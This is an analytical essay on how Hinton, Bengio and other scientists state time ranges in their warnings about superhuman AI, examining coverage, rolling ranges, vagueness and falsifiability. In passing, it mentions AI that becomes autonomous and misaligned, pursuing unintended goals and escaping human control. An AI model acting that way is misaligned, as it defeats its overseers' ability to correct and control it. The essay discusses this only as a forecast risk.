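# Ranges of years in senior scientists' warnings about AI

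## What senior scientists have said about when

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists whose research underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). Since the spring of 2023, both have warned that AI may surpass human intelligence and that people may then lose control of it. Both have also said when they expect this, usually as a range, most often "5 to 20" years.

Scientists who give a range of years may keep the public's trust for longer, because a forecast that spans fifteen years is hard to prove wrong. But they may also prompt less action, because a danger that could arrive in 5 years or in 20 gives governments no deadline. Both arguments depend on what the scientists said, and their statements vary more than the phrase "5 to 20 years" suggests.

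### Why their names carry weight

Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s, when few researchers believed in them. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he and his colleagues proposed backpropagation, an algorithm for training them, in the 1980s, and in 2012 he and two students built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, according to the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*.

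Bengio, who shared the same Turing Award, began his research career in 1986 and works in Montreal. His work on attention, a method that lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, led to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

Expertise is one reason to listen to senior scientists who warn about AI. Another is that they are speaking against their own interest, and people tend to believe such testimony. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without his words reflecting on the company, and he said he partly regretted his life's work. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, described how painful it was to accept that he might have contributed to something destructive. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, singled out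 Hinton's participation in a new warning in September 2026 because many people credit him with the ideas behind the present boom.

Skill at building a technology is different from skill at predicting its future, though, as the two men's own accounts show. Each had believed for most of his career that machines of human ability were many decades away. Bengio wrote that the command of language in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came as a complete surprise to him. The prizewinners also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, said in 2023 that he completely disagreed with the idea that smarter machines would dominate humans. The scientists' standing draws attention to a warning, but it does much less to show that a particular number of years is right.

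### Ranges, point dates and undated warnings

A *range* names an earliest and a latest time. Hinton's "5 to 20 years" is the best-known example. A *point date* names one year, or one number of years. In November 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI. An *undated warning* states that a danger is serious without giving a time. Hinton gave one in the same month, in an interview for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). Asked whether AI might really exterminate mankind, he answered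 that there was "a significant chance of that".

A forecaster may give a range with or without its *coverage*, the probability they assign to the event falling inside it. Bengio calls a range with a stated coverage, such as 95%, a *confidence interval*. A *hedge*, such as "tentatively", also lowers the speaker's commitment, but nobody can measure by how much. A forecast is *vague* if it has no clear meaning, for instance because the speaker has not defined the event. Wide or hedged forecasts are not necessarily vague. For example, a forecast of 5 to 20 years can be perfectly clear despite its width, while "soon" is vague even if it sounds narrow.

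The event matters as much as the years. Some of these statements forecast a capability: AI will be able to do this or that. Others forecast a harm, such as loss of control or human extinction, and a few concern the time left to prepare. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, shows how far apart capability and harm can lie. He defines *superhuman AI* as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and he asks readers to put their own probabilities on four statements, each of which assumes no relevant change in regulation:

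- A: within 10 years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend.
- D: even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect humanity.

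The probability of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

A reader who answers 50% to all four gets a risk of 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19%. Only A includes a date. Someone could be certain of A and still put the risk near zero because they trust the defences in D, so a range of years for superhuman AI is not a forecast of disaster in those years.

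### Hinton, from 2023 to 2026

In an interview that Musto reported for Fox News, Hinton said he had thought "for a long time that we were like 30 to 50 years away" from human-level AI, but now thought it was "maybe only five years away". In the first week of May 2023 he gave a fuller estimate on Twitter of 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking humans.

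In an interview that Technology Times carried, he also allowed for times outside the range, saying he "wouldn't rule out a year or two" and still would not rule out 100 years. He explained that his view of how computers compare with brains had changed, and that he had come to think digital intelligence was very different from the biological kind and probably much better. In May 2023, the range covered the middle of his beliefs, and he did not say how much probability he gave it.

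That December, Asia Business Daily's *There Is a 50% Chance That AI Surpassing Humans Will Seize Control* quoted him, in translation, as giving a 50% chance that AI would surpass human reasoning in as little as 5 years or at most 20. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he gave the same odds without the 5-year lower bound. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said AI would get smarter than people "in the next 20 years" with a probability of 0.5, and would probably be much smarter within a hundred. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the same "50-50 chance" in June, along with his proposal that AI companies devote 20 to 30 per cent of their computing resources to the danger.

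Hinton's even odds are a weak forecast because they give the next 20 years the same probability as later or never. Asked about the chance that AI kills humanity, he told The Spectator Australia that anyone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50%, which he called a sloppy paraphrase of Pascal. He was talking about extinction and may have reached his odds on timing differently, but the remark is a reason not to assume that he calculated them.

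In April 2025 he told CBS that the range was now "4 to 19 years", with a good chance of 10 years or less, PPC Land reported. He said that AI had developed faster than he had expected, according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. Four months later, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he returned to a range of five to 20 years, which he called a "reasonable bet", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

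Meanwhile, the event he was forecasting had changed. In 2023 and 2024 he spoke of machines more intelligent than people. In the 2025 reports, he forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune defines AGI as AI with humanlike abilities, while the Las Vegas paper treats it as the same thing as superintelligence, although humanlike AI and superintelligence could arrive years apart.

His statements from 2026 mix the kinds of forecast more freely. Fortune (2026), covering a talk he gave in New York in late May, reported that he believes AI will surpass human intelligence within the next 20 years and that there is a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30. A year earlier, he had given the same 10% to 20% for a different event, AI taking control from humans, with no time limit, and had called the figure "just a wild guess".

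In October 2026, Hinton gave a much shorter timeframe, telling the Guardian that people are creating "alien beings" and that "we only have a couple of years to adapt to that". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported the remark alongside Hinton's reply to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

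In May, Hinton said superhuman AI could arrive at any point in the next 20 years, and in October he gave society a couple of years to prepare. The October figure does not mean he had shortened his forecast, because preparation has to finish before the danger starts.

### Bengio, Russell and the 2024 Science paper

Bengio changed his mind within months of Hinton. In mid-2023 he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, which he called a 95% confidence interval. In his essay on the psychology of AI researchers, posted after he testified to the US Senate that July, he again gave 5 to 20 years, but for human-level AI and "with 90% confidence". He had previously expected it to take "decades to centuries". The small differences between the two statements suggest that he chose both percentages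 by judgement and that their exact values should not be given much weight. He expected superhuman AI to follow soon after human-level AI, because digital hardware would almost automatically take any machine of human ability past humans.

Bengio and Hinton both gave a range of 5 to 20 years, but with different confidence. Bengio put 95% probability on that range, while Hinton, once he gave odds, put about 50% on it. If superhuman AI has not arrived by the end of 2043, that will count heavily against Bengio's estimate but only slightly against Hinton's.

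Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both give a range of "5 to 20" years, but their estimates are not independent. Counting them as two separate confirmations counts some of the evidence twice. Both men changed their minds over the same few products in the same few months, and Bengio credits Hinton with part of the reasoning, which is that computers running copies of one network can share what they learn much faster than people can. The computers can exchange trillions of numbers, while human speech carries about 39 bits a second.

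Bengio next gave a range in October 2025, when he told the Wall Street Journal that major risks from AI could be five to 10 years away and that people should prepare in case they came sooner. This range concerns harm, so it neither confirms nor revises his 2023 range for superhuman AI. He had argued in 2023 that an AI could do great damage without surpassing people on every front, for example by manipulating or paying them to act for it, so major risks could well come before superhuman AI.

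Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is the senior figure who was warning about loss of control well before 2023. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he put superintelligent AI about eighty years off and remarked that this was more conservative than the typical AI researcher's view. Bengio read the book before publication. He later wrote that he followed the argument but still believed AI research was on a good path, because he thought the danger would become relevant only in a distant future. He accepted much of the reasoning in 2019 but acted on it only in 2023, after sharply shortening his own timeline.

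In May 2024 all three men and 22 co-authors published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal *Science*. They asked readers to take seriously the possibility that AI systems better than humans across many critical domains would arrive within the current decade or the next, meaning by the end of the 2030s. They gave no earliest date and no probability. They called the outcome a possibility, a claim that can be refuted only by showing that the outcome was never possible. Texts that 25 people must all sign tend to use this kind of wording, and they tell a reader less about any one signatory's beliefs than an interview does.

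### The "intelligence explosion" paper of September 2026

Hinton and Bengio next wrote together in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark. In *The window for action may close*, Stan (2026) says that all of them wrote in a personal capacity and traces the paper to a programme on AI science and policy at the University of Cambridge.

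The authors define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It works through a loop in which AI systems take over more of the research and development (R&D) that produces AI. Because these systems can run in very large numbers, they in effect enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues report that the loop has begun to form. In March 2026 AI was doing 1% of Anthropic's R&D work with at most high-level human supervision, and by August it was doing 26%.

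The authors expect AI systems to automate most AI R&D "within a few years", and possibly all of it. They give no date for superhuman AI. Their only calendar date is for a narrower milestone. "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. These are based on a measure from METR, an independent evaluator, of how long a human expert would need for the tasks that AI can complete. This length doubled roughly every 7 months at first, and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024.

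The mid-2028 date depends on the faster pace, a trend less than three years old, continuing for almost two more years. Suppose that in September 2026 a system can do tasks that take a human expert one working day, which is in line with the authors' description of the best systems. If task length doubled every 3 months, it would double seven times in the 21 months to June 2028 and reach 128 working days, about half a year's work. Doubling every 7 months would give only three doublings and a task of 8 working days. At that slower pace, systems would not be able to do the 128-day task until autumn 2030.

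A further figure says how fast things would go once AI had automated all of the research. Here the authors use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of effective research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Under full automation the researchers are themselves AI systems, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, progress fades.

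The historical estimates used in the paper average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of advances at the present rate would take about five weeks.

The authors acknowledge that the uncertainty is large. The key question is whether the ratio λ/β exceeds 1. Their source estimated the ratio for three subfields of AI research, and in two of them the 90% interval extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which may have made software's contribution look larger than it was. The loop could stall if computing power for experiments runs short, if some tasks are hard to automate, or if training runs take months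 however clever the researchers are.

The 17 months begin at full automation, for which the paper gives no date. The paper does not add them to mid-2028 to arrive at the end of 2029, and doing so would be a mistake, because an AI that can finish a project of several months has not necessarily replaced every researcher.

They tell governments that preparation must come in advance, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." This warning ties the time left to an event rather than a year. The paper's one date is also much easier to check than the warnings of 2023. Anyone can look in mid-2028 at the length of the projects that AI completes, but no such test exists for whether AI is "more intelligent than us".

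Two weeks before, leading AI researchers had backed a warning from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This forecast of harm sounds more urgent than any range of years in the record, but it is also vaguer. Constantin's account of Bengio's most recent statement includes no range. On 13 October, he and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

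### The dates on the calendar

A range counted from "now" refers to different years when someone repeats it later, so the table gives the date on which the speaker made each statement. Wording not in quotation marks is paraphrased.

| Speaker | Date | Wording | Event | Coverage | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | 2019 | about eighty years | Capability: superintelligent AI | None | About 2099 |
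| Hinton | May 2023 | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | Capability: AI more intelligent than people | None | 2028–2043 |
| Bengio | Mid-2023 | "5 to 20 years" | Capability: superhuman AI | 95% | 2028–2043 |
| Bengio | Mid-2023 | "5 to 20 years" | Capability: human-level AI | 90% | 2028–2043 |
| Hinton | December 2023 | 5 years at the least, 20 at most | Capability: AI reasons better than people | 50% | 2028–2043 |
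| Hinton | February 2024 | "in the next 20 years" | Capability: AI smarter than people | 50% | By 2044 |
| Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 22 others | May 2024 | this decade or the next | Capability: AI better than people in many critical domains | None ("possibility") | By 2039 |
| Hinton | June 2024 | "in the next 20 years" | Capability: AI more intelligent than people | 50% | By 2044 |
| Hinton | April 2025 | "4 to 19 years" | Capability: superintelligence or AGI | None; "good chance" of 10 years or less | 2029–2044 |
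| Hinton | August 2025 | five to 20 years, a "reasonable bet" | Capability: AGI or superintelligence | None | 2030–2045 |
| Bengio | October 2025 | "five to 10 years" | Harm: major risks | None | 2030–2035 |
| Hinton | May 2026 | within 20 years | Capability: AI surpasses human intelligence | None | By 2046 |
| Hinton | May 2026 | within 30 years | Harm: human extinction | 10–20% | By 2056 |
| Hinton, Bengio and 20 others | September 2026 | "by mid-2028" | Capability: months-long AI R&D projects | None ("tentative") | Mid-2028 |
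| Hinton | October 2026 | "a couple of years to adapt" | Time left to prepare | None | About 2028 |
| Hinton | November 2026 | "a significant chance" | Harm: extermination of mankind | None | Undated |

Hinton's range shrank drastically once, in 2023, and after that it mostly rolled forward. A *rolling range* is one that a speaker repeats with the same numbers in later years, so that its calendar dates move later. Between May 2023 and August 2025, both ends of his range moved two years later. If he had kept his original dates, he would have told the Las Vegas audience "about 3 to 18 years". He was plainly aware of the problem, since in April 2025 he subtracted a year from each end, but the resulting dates were still a year later than his original ones.

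He kept his range at 5 to 20 years even though he told CBS that AI was moving faster than he had expected, which should have brought his forecast nearer. Perhaps he expressed his new view by giving a "good chance" of 10 years or less, and kept the outer limits because he had never been very confident in them. Or "5 to 20" may have become a stock phrase. His words support either reading, and a listener who heard only the range would not have learned that his view had changed.

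Bengio's range for superhuman AI also shrank once, in 2023. He did not shift it to later years in any of his subsequent statements here, because they were about other things. Whether Russell's estimate shrank depends on how much weight his signature on a joint text has. The drop from his personal estimate of eighty years to the joint text's decade and a half is large, but the signers asked only that people take the shorter time seriously.

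### The two arguments, step by step

The argument that ranges protect a scientist's credibility depends on four premises. *Credibility* here means how much an audience believes the scientist, both when the scientist makes the forecast and after its outcome is known.

1. A range is less likely to be proved wrong than a point date.
2. Audiences hear the whole range.
3. Audiences do not mark the speaker down for the width of the range.
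4. Audiences do punish a forecaster whose date passes without the event.

Therefore a scientist who gives a range keeps more credibility than one who gives an exact date.

It is almost a matter of arithmetic that a range of years is more likely to be right than a single year within it, when both forecasts concern the same event. Bengio's 95% over fifteen years averages a little over 6% a year, so if he had spread his belief evenly, any single year he named would probably have been wrong. But if a forecaster renews a range every year, it never runs out, and the forecaster avoids being proved wrong however narrow the range is.

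The other three premises are about people, and each could fail. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reduced both men's ranges to "as little as five years", leaving out the upper figure of 20. Listeners may take a fifteen-year spread as a sign of honesty or of ignorance. A missed date may not be punished, since Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists missed its date and he still drew worldwide attention seven years later. Huang dismissed all of Hinton's predictions more than a year before the earliest date in the 5-to-20-year range.

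The argument that ranges weaken a warning's *policy force*, meaning how far it moves officials or voters to act and how soon, is shorter.

1. Officials act on deadlines.
2. A range sets no deadline.

Therefore a warning that gives a range moves officials less than a warning that gives an exact date.

In 2023, Bengio rejected the first premise, at least as a rule about how governments ought to behave. He pointed out that societies act against future pandemics without knowing when one will come. His own history is some evidence against his view, since the danger from AI didn't move him while he thought it was distant. But the estimate that eventually moved him was a range of years, the earliest of which were close.

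An official can treat the first year of a range as the deadline, just as an engineer builds for the worst flood rather than the average one. On that reading, the date Hinton and Bengio set in 2023 was 2028, the same year that Hinton's "couple of years to adapt" now points to.

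## What a range of years asserts and when it is wrong

The lower end of "5 to 20 years" can serve as a deadline only if the forecaster thinks an earlier arrival is unlikely. Bengio made that clear in 2023 by giving his range 95% confidence. Hinton gave the same range that spring without a probability, so his listeners could not tell how surprised he would be if AI overtook people in 2026.

### Width, hedging and vagueness

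Width, hedging and vagueness can each occur in a forecast without the other two. They are easy to confuse because they all make a forecaster hard to prove wrong.

In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave very wide but clear forecasts for the arrival of artificial superintelligence. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* quotes their figures. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2195. Lifland gave the same chances for before 2028 and after 2165. The ranges span 168 and 137 years, but they are clear because each forecaster specified an 80% chance of arrival within his range.

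Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a single month rather than a range of years, and still hedged it. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, he said in October 2025 that his company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." There is some room to argue about what would count as reaching that milestone. The mid-2028 date in the "intelligence explosion" paper is a clearer case. The paper calls its extrapolations tentative but ties them to a published measure of task length.

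Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 gave a single date without hedging, but it was vague because it didn't define "smarter". *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks it as missed, which is fair if "smarter" means better at everything. But the same site records that a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the gold-medal standard, which very few people could do. Musk's defenders and critics can therefore each cite 2025 as proof that they are right.

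In his May 2023 tweet, Hinton gave a range spanning fifteen years, expressed little confidence in it, and specified neither a probability nor a precise event.

### What coverage adds

The range "5 to 20 years" has no fixed meaning unless the forecaster states its coverage. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives this range in mid-2023 for *T*, the number of years until superhuman AI arrives. Suppose also that the forecaster's beliefs about *T* follow a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of *T* follows a bell curve. This shape suits waiting times because *T* cannot be negative and very long delays remain possible.

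The natural centre is 10 years, since 5 is half of 10 and 20 is double. The forecaster then gives even odds that AI will arrive by mid-2033. A single number, σ (sigma), sets how far the curve spreads, and the coverage of the range is

P(5 ≤ T ≤ 20) = 2Φ(ln 2 / σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. Coverage of 95% requires σ = 0.354, and coverage of 50% requires σ = 1.03. The end of 2027 is 4.5 years after mid-2023, so the chance of arrival by then is Φ(ln 0.45 / σ). That comes to about 1% on the 95% curve and about 22% on the 50% curve.

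| Reading of the forecast | Arrival by the end of 2027 | Arrival 5 to 20 years out | Arrival after 20 years, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage, σ = 0.354 | 1% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 90% coverage, σ = 0.421 | 3% | 90% | 5% |
| 50% coverage, σ = 1.03 | 22% | 50% | 25% |
| Hinton, February 2024: 50% within 20 years | Not fixed | At most 50% | 50% |

An official who hears "5 to 20 years" and wants to know whether to prepare for 2027 could therefore be facing a 1% risk or a 22% risk, which many governments would treat very differently.

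The lognormal curve is an assumption, since neither man gave one. At 95% coverage, the choice of curve hardly matters, because at most 5% is left for all the years outside the range, and the chance of arrival before mid-2028 cannot exceed that. At 50% coverage, that chance could be anything from zero to 50%, and the 22% figure depends on the two tails being equal.

Hinton's statements of 2024 don't fit that assumption. In his Romanes Lecture, he gave a 50% probability by 2044, which leaves the other half for later years or "never" and moves the date of even odds from 2033 to 2044. In the Nobel Prize interview that December, he gave 50% to a range of 5 to 20 years away. He said that AI might take much longer, but that it was "just possible it's a bit shorter", so he placed most of the remaining half after the range and little of it before. He then said that AI was "quite likely" to have overtaken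 people within 20 years, which sounds like more than even odds. He probably gave "never" only a small share, because he also said that leading researchers hardly disagree that it will happen unless people blow themselves up first.

Bengio's wording doesn't match his number perfectly either. In the answer that contains the 95% interval, he wrote that superhuman AI might take many more decades "if we are lucky", and that it was "quite possible" that current proposals would radically improve performance within a few years. On the 95% curve, an arrival within four and a half years has a probability of about 1%, which few people would call quite possible. He may have meant five or more by "a few years", or been thinking of progress that stopped short of superhuman AI. He may also have chosen a higher percentage than he believed.

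### Too early or too late

One way Bengio's 2023 forecast, which gives the same range of years as Hinton's, can be wrong is if superhuman AI has not arrived by mid-2043. Nobody can show that the forecast is wrong in this way before then, because it allows for superhuman AI to arrive as late as that date.

Shorter ranges have failed in this way. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue, attributes to Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, a 1970 forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was "three to eight years" away. No such machine existed by 1978. The catalogue also lists as falsified the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 statement that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. That verdict is too harsh, because a forecast that an event is more probable than not can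 still leave a 49% chance that it won't happen, and Hinton's even odds leave a 50% chance.

The forecast is wrong if superhuman AI arrives before mid-2028. Anyone who put 95% on the range in 2023 considered this very unlikely, but by late 2026 several forecasters were taking it seriously. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

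Recent forecasts have also mostly erred in that direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected much less progress than occurred, and so did the public. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever a company leader promised in six months to take six to 18. The forecasts covered particular abilities over a short period, so they don't prove that the last steps to superhuman AI will also come early. But they make it risky to assume that it can't arrive earlier than forecast.

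An arrival in 2027 would not, strictly speaking, prove Bengio wrong, because a 95% range should miss one time in 20. Statisticians judge such ranges over many forecasts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines *calibration* as the statistical consistency between forecasts and outcomes, so a calibrated forecaster's 95% ranges contain the outcome about 95% of the time. Superhuman AI can arrive for the first time only once, and a single event cannot show whether anyone is calibrated.

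An early arrival would still be strong evidence against Bengio's 95% coverage, though it would support his reason for worrying. An arrival by the end of 2027 has a probability of 1.2% on the 95% curve and 21.9% on the 50% curve, about 18 times as much. Someone who had thought the two curves equally reasonable would then be about 95% sure that the wider 50% curve was better.

Hinton's May 2023 forecast is much harder to refute. He would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years, so no arrival date in that span contradicts him.

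### Rolling ranges

A forecaster who counts years from the day of speaking should normally subtract one for each year that passes. On a wide curve, the numbers should shrink a little more slowly, because each year without an arrival is slight evidence that the event is further away than the forecaster thought. The 50% curve above gives a 1.3% chance of arrival in the first year. If that year passes without an arrival, the forecaster removes it and scales up the rest, which leaves the middle half of the curve running from 4.2 to 19.2 years. Hinton got almost the same numbers by subtracting one. In the Nobel interview he began with five to 20 years, then remembered that this had been his guess a year before. "I guess my guess now is between four and 19 years," he said.

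After two years the same calculation gives 3.7 to 19 years, but by then Hinton had gone back to his old numbers.

Could an honest forecaster go on saying "5 to 20" every year? It would make sense for someone who believes that the chance of arrival is the same each year, however long people have already waited. Radioactive atoms behave in this way, since an old atom is no closer to decaying than a new one. If the yearly rate is *h*, then the probability of arrival between 5 and 20 years from now is

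e^(−5h) − e^(−20h).

This probability peaks at about 47%, when *h* is about 0.092, so someone with this belief could not put even 50% on the range, let alone Bengio's 95%. Both men's stated probabilities therefore imply that the event becomes more likely in some years than in others, and that their numbers must change as those years approach.

New evidence can also justify a later date, though Hinton thought AI was moving faster than he had expected. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a forecaster was asked how another year's data would affect the group's uncertainty. The forecaster answered that the uncertainty should shrink on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily grow in a particular year, especially if the event came to look more distant, because the probability would then spread over many more future years.

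Anyone who plans to repeat a range can check it by converting it to dates. If a forecaster says "5 to 20 years" in 2023 and already expects to say the same in 2025, they believe the event will happen between 2030 and 2045. Their forecast in 2023 should therefore be 7 to 22 years. If they are unwilling to say that, something is wrong with their plan to repeat the old numbers.

A forecaster who repeats a range is hard to hold to account, because each statement covers different calendar years. If AI surpasses people in 2029, Hinton's May 2023 range (2028 to 2043) will be right and his August 2025 range (2030 to 2045) will be wrong. If it does so in 2044, only the later range will be right. An admirer can cite whichever range fits and credit him with a correct forecast for any year from 2028 to 2045.

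Rolling a range forward moves both its first and last years later, so superhuman AI is less likely to arrive after the range but more likely to arrive before it. If it arrives in 2029, Hinton's most recent range will be the wrong one, although he had more evidence when he gave it. He could avoid this problem by naming calendar years, because listeners would notice if "2028 to 2043" became "2030 to 2045".

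### "Smarter than us"

A forecast is much harder to prove wrong when the event is undefined than when the range is simply restated each year. Restating a range moves it by one year each time, but a dispute over what the forecaster meant can move the outcome by decades. To prevent such disputes, forecasters set a *resolution criterion* in advance, a test that settles whether the event has happened, but "smarter than us" comes with no such test.

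In 2023 this looked like a problem for the distant future, because no AI system came close to the best human experts. By November 2026 it had become a practical one. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes in that month's news a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. A system that can do this is better than most mathematicians at some of their work. But Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes AI skills as "spiky". It argues that AI will beat experts by being far superhuman in some respects while being foolish in others, such as getting distracted and losing track of the problem.

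AI's skills are so uneven that the same history can support any verdict on "5 to 20 years" from mid-2023, and a forecaster who never defined "smarter than people" can choose a definition afterwards. Someone who counts success at the hardest problems in one science can say that AI became smarter than people in 2026, before the range begins. Someone who requires AI to outperform experts at nearly all work done on a computer may date this to the late 2020s or the 2030s, inside the range. Someone who also requires physical skill, or good judgement in every part of life, might have to wait until after 2043, when the range ends.

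Reporters can also choose a definition of AGI for Hinton. zhangxinyue (2025), covering his August 2025 talk, described AGI as "matching or surpassing human intellect across most domains", a much less demanding definition than the Las Vegas Review-Journal gave for the same range.

A gradual change is predictable once somebody has chosen a threshold, though people may disagree about whether the threshold measures what they care about. Children grow up gradually, for example, but it is easy to predict when they will reach the legal threshold of 18. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* therefore goes too far when it argues that the ability to predict superintelligence becomes moot if nobody can pinpoint when it comes into existence.

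Bengio's 2023 poll is more careful. Its first item says that within 10 years, people will know how to build superhuman AI cheaply enough for a midsize company to afford, and that period ends in mid-2033. Bengio defined "superhuman" and asked each respondent for a probability, so respondents had to state their confidence. He designed the poll this way because he wanted people to consider "better-defined events" that could lead to catastrophe, instead of predicting catastrophe directly.

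Because of the cost condition, an AI that only the three or four richest companies could afford to train would satisfy his forecast of superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years, but not this item. On the other hand, the item requires only that people know how to build the system, so it could come true before anyone had built a cheap one. A person could therefore sensibly give these two related events different dates.

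The condition that regulation stays as it is also matters, because people who warn about a danger hope that governments will act. If governments do act, the danger may come later or not at all, and an unconditional forecast would look wrong because the warning had worked. Under Bengio's wording, a major new law would cancel the forecast rather than refute it. This is fair to the forecaster, but people could disagree over which laws are "structural and relevant". Bengio also did not say how many tasks make up a "vast array", or how much a midsize company can spend. His forecast is far easier to judge than "smarter than us", though two honest judges could still disagree about it in 2033.

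Forecasts of narrower events can be tested more strictly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR's benchmark. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These medians differ by as much as nine years, but all three groups answered the same question, so results on the benchmark will show which was closest. The institute also asked what length of task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The three medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey was taken, and can be checked within weeks.

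This precision makes the forecast less relevant to the danger, since an AI could complete an eight-hour programming task without endangering anyone. The statements that matter most to policy are often the hardest to test. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises an interview on 6 October 2026 in which Hinton said that perhaps only one or two years remained to put regulation and safety testing in place if AI kept improving fast and began to help build its successors. That range is narrow, but it would be hard to tell if it was wrong, because governments could still be passing laws in 2029 whether or not it was already too late for laws to help.

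### What a forecast rules out

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that a statement is more informative the more possible observations it rules out. For example, "It will rain at noon tomorrow" rules out a dry noon, but "It will rain or it will not" rules out nothing, so it gives no one a reason to take an umbrella.

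The claim that "AI will one day surpass people" has very little content, because no number of years without such AI could contradict it. Adding a last year gives people something to check, and adding a first year means the claim would also be wrong if such AI arrived early. The word "could" makes a range of years much harder to contradict. For example, Fortune reported Bengio's view that people could start seeing major risks from AI in five to 10 years. A decade without major risks would not contradict this, because they could still have appeared.

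Popper also saw that saying more means a greater chance of being wrong. The probability that superhuman AI arrives in 2033 is about 11% on the 95% curve and about 4% on the 50% curve. If scientists cared only about avoiding error, they would always choose a wide forecast over a narrow one, and the safest forecast would be one that ruled nothing out.

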